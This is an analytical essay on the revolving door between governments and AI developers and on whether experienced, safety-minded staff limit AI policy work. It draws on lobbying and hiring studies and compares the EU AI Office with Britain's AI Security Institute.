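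*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) is the best-known attempt to separate the value of lobbyists' knowledge from the value of their connections. It tracks the revenue of American lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress after that politician left office. The lobbyists knew just as much about legislation the day after, so a sudden fall in revenue would suggest that clients had been paying for the connection. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left, and the fall was immediate and lasting.

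In a 2011 draft, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used six-monthly lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare each lobbyist's revenue before and after the politician they had worked for left Congress. They also compared these lobbyists with others who had worked for politicians of the same party in the same chamber. Departing senators affected 88 lobbyists, and departing members of the House affected 145. A typical lobbyist in the Senate group lost about $182,000 a year in revenue. That figure isn't lost income, because it counts the full value of any contract that several lobbyists shared.

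The drop was large for lobbyists linked to senators on the finance and appropriations committees, and to members of the House committee that writes tax law. Lobbyists whose former bosses sat on none of these committees had no detectable drop. Clients evidently valued contacts with the legislators who control taxes and spending.

Contacts probably account for more than 24% of a lobbyist's worth, because that figure covers only the former boss, and someone who has spent years in the Senate knows plenty of other people there. Lobbyists often say that clients pay for their ability or expertise, and some earlier surveys suggested the same, but lobbyists have a reason to prefer that explanation.

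Researchers have also asked whether the hope of a later job changes how regulators behave while they are still in government. Regulators might go easy on companies that could hire them, or they might be tough to show future employers how good they are. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, reviews this work and finds support for both theories. It cites a 2018 paper by Tabakovic and Wollmann for the first and a 2015 paper by DeHaan and colleagues, on civil cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, for the second. Both may be right, because employers reward different things, and a law firm that defends companies may want the official who won the hardest cases.

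The same incentives could affect a government tester of AI models who hopes to work for a developer one day. She might ignore a weakness to stay on good terms with the company, or she might find one that its own staff had missed and get a job offer because of it. A safety team would presumably prefer the candidate who found the weakness, but a government affairs team might not.

### The Japanese study

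Incerti's own research covers Japan, where civil servants usually retire at around 60 and then take another job. The law requires them to report that first job, and Incerti analysed more than 12,000 such moves from 2009 to 2019. About half were to companies and the rest to non-profits and public corporations. Incerti measured the benefit to employers in three ways.

Incerti compared government loans to companies that hired a former official with loans to similar companies that did not. In the second and third years after the hire, the hiring companies had roughly 3 billion yen more in loans, but the gap had closed by the fifth year. Hires from the finance and economy ministries seem to account for the effect, since hires from other ministries made no visible difference. The overall result is somewhat fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Incerti matched companies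 on two earlier years instead of one.

**Share prices.** Incerti used newspaper announcements to find the day investors learned of 47 very senior hires of former officials. The companies' shares rose by about 1.2% more than the market that day, though this could be chance. When the former official took a job inside the company, the rise was about 2.2% and unlikely to be chance. Board appointments made almost no difference.

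Negotiated contracts were about 50 million yen larger for non-profits with former officials as directors. The effect didn't appear for officials who had just retired, and Incerti suggests that some wait out a two-year ban on joining organisations they had dealt with. The first digits of the negotiated contracts' values also departed from the pattern accountants expect in honest figures, while those of contracts won in open bidding fitted it closely. This raises suspicion of price fixing but doesn't prove it.

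Incerti also interviewed 19 officials, executives and others, who often said the officials' value lay more in connections and access than in technical or managerial skill.

Other research in Incerti's review has mixed results. South Korean universities that employed former officials received more grants. American companies with ties to the US Trade Representative's office reduced their lobbying, so a company's reported lobbying could fall while its influence rises. But Brazilian medical suppliers that hired former officials offered the government lower prices, which is hard to call a loss to the public.

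### How much of this applies to AI

These studies fit some AI policy jobs much better than others. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues left out lobbyists who work directly for one company, because they couldn't measure what each one brought in. Most senior policy staff at developers are in that group. Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, the former aides to Senator Lindsey Graham whom OpenAI hired, have backgrounds like those of the lobbyists in the study. Part of what they offer OpenAI probably depends on Graham being in the Senate.

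The finding also makes it hard to explain the hiring of Biden officials in early 2025 as a way to buy access. Their bosses had just lost power, and the Senate result suggests that their contacts lost much of their value at once. Employers more likely wanted their knowledge of the agencies or were betting on the next election.

Japan is a weaker comparison because its officials are mostly generalists who leave at the end of their careers and rarely return, while American officials who work on AI often have technical or legal skills, leave in mid-career and may go back. The source of the gains is still relevant. They came from ministries that control loans and industrial policy, or from contracts that officials negotiated without open bidding. The closest match at a developer is selling to government. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Defense Department official, leads OpenAI's national-security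 partnerships, according to the Revolving Door Project. The Japanese evidence is more relevant to a job like hers than to writing a safety framework.

These studies measured countable outcomes such as revenue, loans, share prices and contracts. None examined whether a company became more careful after it hired a former regulator, which is the most important question for frontier policy.

### The case that developers are buying influence

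The Revolving Door Project argues that developers want light regulation and government contracts, and that former officials help them get both. Its newsletter discusses the hiring alongside the industry's other political spending. OpenAI has ties to two trade groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, that lobbied against AB 1064, a California bill to restrict children's access to chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In May 2026 Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association, while attorneys general of both parties were pursuing AI companies over harm to users.

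The newsletter shows that the companies spend heavily to influence government, which few people doubt, but not what the former officials added. Trade groups fought AB 1064, and the newsletter doesn't connect any former Biden official with the veto. The academic studies support the critics better, since they found that connected hires brought in substantial money in other industries, and AI is probably not entirely different.

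The group objects to rehiring these people because they could bring the industry's views back into government. The research on lobbyists and on Japan can't be used to test this, because it follows people only after they leave government. Some may return with a better idea of where developers cut corners, which an agency would want to know. Others will own shares in a former employer or hope to work there again, and selling the shares deals with only the first conflict.

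Another version of the argument is about the supply of independent experts. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) used papers published between 2000 and 2020 to track AI researchers who moved from universities to companies. It found a growing net flow to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook, especially from elite universities. Researchers with more influential work were more likely to move. Compared with similar researchers who stayed, those who moved had more citations at first, but this advantage shrank the longer they remained in industry.

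Jurowetzki and colleagues worry that this leaves fewer people to do research in the public interest and makes it harder for governments to regulate AI. Their evidence covers scientists and citations, so it applies to policy staff only by analogy. It is also dated, since it stops before ChatGPT. Fewer citations might only mean that companies let people publish less, while their work still influences products. But that would still support the concern, because the public would have less of what these scientists know.

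### The reply

Defenders of these moves say that people who care about the public interest should go where the decisions are made. Developers decide what to test, what to release and when to stop, often before any law applies. A former official who joins them can explain what regulators fear and why a rule exists. Ball gave a version of this argument for joining OpenAI, and Christiano joined its foundation's board because he thought the company could reduce the danger.

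The reply is convincing for jobs with a say over testing or release, where someone can use what they learned in government every week. It is much less convincing for a lobbyist, who has to defend the company's position whatever they think of it. Even in the better jobs, executives can overrule policy staff. The citation study hints that the benefit also fades. A former official's knowledge of an agency goes out of date as its staff and priorities change, so any good it does probably comes mostly in the first few years.

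Both sides are also talking about the same knowledge. A person who knows which questions a government examiner will ask can help a developer fix the problem before the examiner arrives, or help it prepare a good answer and leave the problem unfixed. A cooling-off rule can't separate these uses, because both happen inside the company. The better safeguards are in the job itself: freedom to publish, the right to take an objection to the board, and a bonus that doesn't depend on a launch date.

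Incerti adds the defence that the revolving door helps government agencies recruit. Government pay is low, and the prospect of a good job afterwards attracts people who would otherwise never apply. Officials in Japan said so in interviews, and the head of the British government's legal department has said she is "all in favor" of the revolving door for this reason. In the vacancy model, the prospect of a later job at OpenAI might raise the chance that an outsider takes a government post. A strict ban on such moves could then leave agencies with fewer experts, even though those they had would stay longer.

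The prospect of a better-paid industry job could plausibly draw young specialists into government, since they could spend three years testing models there and then triple their salary. It did not fill the cyber director's office, which was at half strength during an AI boom, although the administration may not have been trying very hard to hire. Agencies can't match developers' pay, but they can avoid depending on one person. Lind's deputy could have carried on his work, but she left a week before he announced his departure.

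## Whether experienced, safety-minded staff are the binding constraint

When Lind left the cyber director's office, it had about half the staff it could have had. A shortage of experienced people could explain that, but so could low pay, slow hiring or a lack of interest among the people in charge. GovAI believes that experienced people are much of what AI policy needs most. Funders who agree will spend money on finding and training them, which would be a mistake if the main obstacle is something else.

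Experienced, safety-minded staff are the binding constraint on AI policy work if adding more of them would raise output while easing other constraints wouldn't. This is a stricter claim than saying such people are scarce, because a field can be short of several things while only one limits its output.

### A worked example

Suppose the field has ten supervisors, each able to guide four junior staff. It also has 300 trained juniors who want jobs and enough money to employ 60 of them. All these numbers are invented. The number of juniors who end up doing supervised work is the smallest of three figures:

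min(4 × supervisors, trained juniors, funded posts) = min(40, 300, 60) = 40.

Suppose the field has plenty of trained juniors, enough money to employ 60 of them, and ten supervisors who can each guide four. Supervisors are the binding constraint, because only 40 juniors can work. Training another hundred juniors or funding twenty more posts would not change that, but one extra supervisor would put four more juniors to work. If the field recruited ten more supervisors, it could guide 80 juniors but pay only 60. Money would then be the binding constraint, and five more supervisors would have been enough to put all 60 to work.

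| Supervisors | Trained juniors | Funded posts | Juniors at work | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 60 | 40 | Supervisors |
| 10 | 400 | 80 | 40 | Supervisors |
| 15 | 300 | 60 | 60 | Supervisors and money together |
| 20 | 300 | 60 | 60 | Money |
| 20 | 300 | 100 | 80 | Supervisors |

The formula treats the field as one employer, which it isn't. Suppose two institutes have five supervisors each, but one has money for ten juniors and the other for 50. The first employs ten and the second can guide only 20, so the total is 30, although the field has enough supervisors for 40. If two supervisors move to the richer institute, the total rises to 38 without any new supervisors joining the field. A developer that hires from a think tank could in principle help in the same way, as long as it gives the person more to do.

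The formula also treats money and experience as separate constraints, although money can buy experience. A high enough salary would attract a supervisor from a law firm or a ministry. So an employer that says it can't find experienced people usually means it can't find them at the salary it offers, in its city and in the time it has.

### What employers say they lack

In 2023 Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of people hiring for AI governance work at research organisations, think tanks and developers. They wanted researchers who could develop and pursue their own agenda, particularly one that produced concrete proposals for governments and companies. Some teams at developers also wanted people who could get a policy adopted inside the company. The interviewees described these requirements as skills rather than years of service, and thought experience inside a government or a developer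 was very helpful but not strictly necessary.

Those interviews took place before the EU's AI Act became law and while governments were only starting to set up bodies to test AI models, so they are now mostly of historical interest. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, still rates them as by far the most comprehensive public account of hiring needs in AI governance.

For that review, the author collected the posts and documents available in late April 2026 about hiring and training in AI safety over roughly the previous three years, leaving out those that seemed unreliable, outdated or repetitive. The author also talked to several people in the field and drew on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff.

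The reviewer found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work and guessed that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few admitted fewer people than they had room for, which the reviewer took as a possible sign that few applicants met the basic requirements. More recent, unpublished data pointed to a need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

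The reviewer was least certain about policy, writing that there was "close to zero information" in public about what policy organisations need. Much of the material on other jobs came from a few people, mainly at Coefficient Giving and at MATS, a research training programme. The reviewer had been involved in AI safety for only four months, though several people with more experience commented on the draft. So the best recent evidence that AI policy lacks experienced people is one person's summary of data that outsiders can't check.

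The evidence is better for technical research. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that a shortage of experienced researchers was forcing organisations to hire only juniors who could contribute without much supervision. This is an example of the first row of the table, since employers short of supervisors have to turn away good juniors. Policy institutes also rely on senior people to guide junior ones, so the same may well be happening there, but nobody has conducted similar interviews there in the past three years.

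Surveys of leaders provide limited evidence on this question. In one from 2023, respondents often named information-security experts as a group the field particularly needed. The 2024 survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, ranked leadership and strategy skills as the most valuable to recruit, but it covered the whole movement, including people who work on global poverty and animal welfare. Surveys like these also ask leaders what they would like more of without asking what they would give up to get it. The director of an institute that is about to run out of money could still sincerely answer "leadership". It would be more useful to ask how large a donation she would turn down in exchange for one more senior colleague.

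Counting vacancies may also understate a shortage of leaders. The reviewer pointed out that when an organisation can't replace a departing leader, one of its researchers may take over out of duty. The post then looks filled, but the organisation has lost a researcher and may have gained a poor manager.

### Pay and slow procedure

Enough experienced people may exist but turn down public employers' offers or never receive them. The best argument for this explanation is the comparison between the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute.

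The European Commission opened its AI Office on 29 May 2024 to put the AI Act into effect. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported on 17 June that the Commission had filled every leadership post except head of the AI safety unit and chief scientific adviser. Those two posts most needed someone who understood advanced AI. The Commission could fill the others by promoting officials who had been doing similar work.

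The Commission took about 18 months to find a head for the safety unit, Matthieu Delescluse, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). Until then, the head of the AI Office also ran the unit. Finding a lead scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission opened the search to outsiders only after finding nobody suitable among its own staff, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. Applications closed in December 2024, but Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May despite dozens of applications. Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control, had the job by the end of July 2026, more than two years after the office opened. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the appointment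 as enforcement began.

Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had warned in 2024 that this might happen. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* argued that the Commission was very unlikely to have a leading AI scientist on staff, that a suitable outsider could earn six or seven figures at a developer, and that talent was the "number one bottleneck" for an institution of this kind. They were right about the search inside the Commission. But a shortage of scientists doesn't easily explain why it took about 19 months after applications closed to appoint an Oxford professor.

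Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, gives several reasons for the office's slow hiring. Advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, were good pay for most professions but far below what developers offer technical staff. Recruitment took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and helps to fund Transformer's publisher. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under some pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that there were few European AI experts and that many preferred London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

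Britain's AI Security Institute had fewer of these problems. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the civil service's bureaucracy. It began with £100 million, over twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, and could pay technical staff more than ordinary civil servants. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job notice *Director AISI*.

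The EU unit that oversees the most advanced models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Earlier that year, however, the Commission had told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). According to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, over 150 people are probably needed, and recruitment has been slow largely because of rigid pay scales.

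The two bodies were recruiting for similar work in the same years, and at least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. Better terms therefore bring in more people, so the supply isn't fixed. It is harder to say which terms mattered, because Britain offered higher pay, a larger budget, faster hiring, looser nationality rules and a job in London all at once.

Pay can't be the whole explanation, because even Britain's AI Security Institute pays far less than developers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 and that many had given up packages worth millions of dollars. Hogarth had sold his Anthropic shares to avoid a conflict of interest, which he called "expensive". Recruiting was still difficult, and retention may be too. The institute's careers page,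 *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director, and in October 2026 the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the research director post.

Britain's advantage is mostly in technical jobs rather than policy ones. The institute's careers page describes the extra pay allowance as a feature of technical posts, and those are the only posts open to almost any nationality. Policy staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. A former trade negotiator choosing between London and Brussels might therefore see less difference than a machine-learning engineer would.

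The British institute advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500. The top of that range is about $219,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used, less than the $250,000 minimum that Horizon's Rapid Response scheme offers senior fellows. An employer's pension contribution of about 29% of basic pay narrows or closes the gap. The institute had an interim director in May 2026. By 30 November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that day. If one of them got the advertised job, Britain filled it within six months, about a third of the time the Commission took to find a head for its safety unit.

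American evidence points even more directly to hiring procedures as the constraint. In August 2024 CSET held an invitation-only discussion about the federal government as an employer of AI specialists, which *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises without naming the participants. One participant said the government had no problem attracting talented technologists, but that hiring took so long that many dropped out. Others quickly agreed, and many considered this the crucial problem to solve.

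Participants also said that some agencies hired specialists to "do AI" without a defined project and then moved them to general IT work. Other agencies, they said, started people near the top of the federal pay scale to compete with companies, which left those hires little room for promotion. One participant estimated that the government had failed to identify 20% of the AI talent it already employed. The participants were a small, self-selected group and talked mainly about technologists, but a shortage of experienced people would not cause any of these problems. An agency could fix most of them with the staff and candidates it already has.

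For public agencies, then, pay and procedure explain hiring difficulties better than a general shortage does. But someone who moves from the AI Office to the British institute doesn't add to the field, so better terms help the field overall only if they bring in outsiders or keep people who would have left it.

### Money, and what funders will pay for

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is the clearest case of an organisation that closed because it ran out of money. The Washington advocacy group asked Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, such as mandatory outside audits of the most advanced models. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that its usual donors had declined to continue and that it would have to close within 30 days without new funding. CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the group was winding down.

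In Green-Lowe's account, lack of experience and lack of money limited the centre's growth at different times. CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It made its first professional hires that winter, but most of the volunteers soon left and it had to raise more money before it could replace them. For much of that time Green-Lowe drafted model legislation, managed the team, recruited staff and wrote the funding applications, because the centre had no fundraiser until October 2024. It reached its full size of ten people in January 2025, but a few months later it had no money to pay its experienced team.

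By then, Green-Lowe wrote, the staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted their changes to draft bills. None of those bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. If the work was good, CAIP's binding constraint was money, because the staff were in place and a few more grants would have kept them working.

Donors may have thought the work wasn't good enough. People who worked at CAIP have since accepted that it hired too quickly and put some staff in jobs that didn't suit them. If donors would have funded the same programme under a better team, then lack of money was only the immediate cause of the closure, and the underlying problem was a lack of experienced management from the start. Outsiders can't tell whether this is what happened, because the donors haven't published their reasons.

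Green-Lowe argued more broadly, in a series of posts, that people who worry about AI risk should spend more on advocacy and less on research. He also blamed institutional problems among funders for the imbalance. Others have raised the related concern that AI policy grantmakers have little direct experience of advocacy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that a grantmaker working on AI governance, when asked about this, replied that advocacy experience is worth less than people think, because policy results are slow and hard to trace to anyone's actions. Even experienced advocates often disagree strongly about what worked.

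If the grantmaker is right, that weakens the claim that the field needs experienced people, and not only at foundations. Someone who has spent fifteen years in politics without learning which efforts succeed isn't obviously a better judge of strategy than a clever person with two years' experience. But experience also teaches things like which committee will block a bill and which staff member actually writes the senator's amendments, and an advocate learns within weeks whether she was right about those. The grantmaker's argument therefore applies much better to choosing a strategy than to carrying one out, and AI policy needs people who can do both. The grantmaker also wasn't a neutral judge of how much experience matters, having started the job early in their career, as the reviewer disclosed.

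Funders also have a staffing problem. The review cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety, and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell said these teams were so stretched that they often missed good opportunities. Coefficient Giving has struggled to find suitable candidates. In the invented example, a donor might be ready to pay for 80 posts when there were only enough grantmakers to assess 60. The field would look short of funds to applicants who received no answer, but more money wouldn't help.

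Hiring senior people as grantmakers would take them away from the work that foundations want to fund. Foundations have therefore often hired and trained junior people instead, which suggests that they can ease the staffing constraint without many experienced hires. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team in the same time.

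Which projects get funded matters as well as the total amount of money. The reviewer thought that Coefficient Giving probably supplied well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, and noted that it doesn't fund some whole categories of projects. An advocacy group in one of those categories can be short of money while a research institute has more than it can spend well. Their directors would reach opposite conclusions about the field, even though each described their own position accurately.

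Anthropic's planned stock-market listing may be a better test than any of these arguments. Some of its employees have pledged shares to charity, and a good part of that money is likely to go to AI safety. If institutes get more funding and their senior posts stay empty, the constraint was experienced people, whereas if the posts fill quickly, it was money. The test will be imperfect because the listing will also make some of Anthropic's policy staff rich enough to leave for a think tank, so money and experienced people could arrive together.

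### Many applicants, few hires

The reviewer heard that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The Generator Residency's organisers had said much the same. The applicants may be unsuitable, or employers may be failing to recognise the good ones.

The reviewer thought selection errors were at least part of the problem. Even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and some fellowships receive thousands of applications for each intake, so staff can spend very little time on each one. Many promising people must therefore be rejected for more or less random reasons. Programmes could recover some of them with little effort by telling rejected applicants that they nearly got in, or by sending them straight to another programme's interviews. If AI policy is losing people this way,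 these small changes would bring more people into the field without training anybody.

Some readers who commented on the review thought employers were also searching too narrowly. The reviewer had written that, apart from organisers in effective altruism, almost no pools of people with field-building experience exist outside AI safety. When one reader questioned this, the reviewer explained that such people are hard to find because their job titles don't identify them. Another reader still disagreed, suggesting that "perhaps we're not looking in the right places", and pointed to the environmental movement. The Sierra Club, founded about 130 years ago, has chapters in every American state, and the labour, religious and voter-registration movements employ thousands more organisers.

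This exchange was about people who recruit and organise, but the point also applies to policy. Lobbyists for environmental groups have spent decades getting technical rules through hostile legislatures. An institute that considers only people with a record in AI will miss them. GovAI's plans for mid-career entrants and CAIS's choice of a retired naval officer suggest that some employers have begun to look beyond that group.

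Some limits on the pool are real, though, and employers can't remove them by reading applications more carefully. The reviewer noted that American policy work usually requires living in or near Washington and EU work requires living in Brussels, while many government posts require a particular citizenship, security clearance or degree. The bank lawyer who wants to move into AI policy may have the skills an agency needs and still be ineligible because of nationality.

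### People in post without power

Extra staff also add little if decision-makers ignore their work. For example, if executives usually overrule their policy staff, doubling a developer's frontier policy team would not change its decisions.

Governments provide a cleaner comparison. Britain's institute has about 200 people and no regulatory power. It depends on companies for access to their models, and its researchers don't learn how developers train them. The EU's safety unit has about 40 people, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, order extra safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Companies that refuse face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico.

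If a lack of authority is what limits this work, the smaller body should now change more of what developers do, but it is too early to say whether it will. The British institute has already had some effect without legal power, which suggests that skilled staff matter even when they can only advise. Its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, and Xander Davies, who leads its red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

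The EU's experience before August 2026 is limited evidence that experienced staff are the binding constraint. The Commission missed its 2 May 2025 deadline for the code of practice, which tells developers how to comply with the Act, while the safety unit had no permanent head and the office had no scientific adviser. But 27 governments and most of the world's large AI companies had an interest in the text, so an experienced head might have missed the deadline too.

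The new enforcement powers may also make it easier for Brussels to recruit, because experienced officials are more likely to accept jobs that carry real power. The Commission expects to have about 40 more posts in 2027 across its two enforcement units, which together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. How quickly it fills them at the same rigid salaries will give some indication of how much candidates value the powers.

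### Experienced people and safety-minded people

Employers often find experience and a concern for safety in different people. The reviewer heard that candidates for senior operations jobs are mostly either young people who share an organisation's aims or experienced people who don't. The grantmaker described the same choice and usually preferred the young candidate, reasoning that experience comes with time while judgement and commitment may not. These are anecdotes from two kinds of job outside policy.

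Delescluse, the head of the EU safety unit, spent much of his career on telecommunications policy, roaming charges and the distribution of EU research money. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. After 18 months, the Commission chose someone for his knowledge of its own workings rather than of the risks. The British institute could have made a similar choice, since its notice for a director allowed candidates to have a proven ability to acquire technical expertise quickly instead of an existing understanding of AI.

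Neither example shows that the person lacks concern about severe harm. A telecoms official may take it more seriously at work than a researcher who has read widely about AI risk. Some interviewers mistake familiarity with the AI safety community for commitment, and employers that do this will report a shortage of safety-minded candidates that they partly caused.

The size of the shortage also depends on whether one person needs to have both qualities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the field has 50 experienced people and 100 safety-minded ones, with only five people in both groups. An employer that insists on both qualities has five candidates. If employers can pair an experienced person with a safety-minded colleague, the field can form up to 50 such teams. CAIS seems to have paired people this way at its Washington institute, and Brundage proposes much the same for audit teams.

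Pairs ease the shortage of rare people but cost two salaries instead of one. They also work badly in some jobs. A policy lead who is alone with the chief executive an hour before a launch can't ask a colleague whether an objection is worth making. For such posts the field probably does need people who are both experienced and safety-minded, and there are few of them. For the larger number of jobs that involve drafting, research or dealing with legislators, a sensible team can supply what any one member lacks.

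Developers and institutes also seem to be short of different things. OpenAI and Anthropic have hired dozens of former officials, so they don't lack experience, and more of it wouldn't necessarily make them more careful. Institutes and training programmes have hundreds of young people concerned about safety but few senior people to guide them. A single programme to supply "experienced, safety-minded staff" would have to prioritise concern for safety when recruiting for developers and experience when recruiting for institutes.

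### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about how hiring goes. An employer's records would often be enough to tell them apart.

| What to measure | If experienced people are scarce | If something else binds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fill senior posts | Long at nearly all employers, including well-paid ones | Long mainly where procedures are slow |
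| Offers that candidates decline | Candidates choose another AI policy job | Candidates cite pay, delay or lack of authority |
| Senior pay compared with junior pay | Rises faster, at least where employers can raise it | Changes little |
| Senior vacancies after a large new grant | Stay open | Fill within months |
| Later careers of rejected applicants | Few do well in similar jobs | Many do well for other employers |

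No single measure would be decisive. Public pay scales are fixed by law and can stay flat during a severe shortage, so pay trends are better evidence at institutes and developers. A long search can reflect a cautious employer rather than a shortage. An institute that made four offers in a year, lost three candidates to OpenAI and then raised its salary would have good evidence of a shortage. One that rejected 300 applicants and made no offers would have much weaker evidence, even if its director felt the shortage just as strongly.

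Very little of this information is public. The time the EU took to fill its two posts is known only because journalists followed the vacancies. Job notices give salaries only at the time of posting, and developers don't publish what their senior policy staff earn in shares. The reviewer also listed missing data, including the hiring needs of policy organisations, the supply of leaders and any recent, reliable count of people working full-time on AI safety. Without that count, nobody can tell whether the field is growing faster than the number of senior staff.

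Most employers already have the remaining hiring data in their files. An institute could publish when it advertised each senior post, how many people it interviewed, how many offers it made and why candidates refused, without identifying anyone. Few will choose to, because a record of refusals is embarrassing. Coefficient Giving is better placed to get the figures, since it could ask for them in its grantees' reports and publish the totals.
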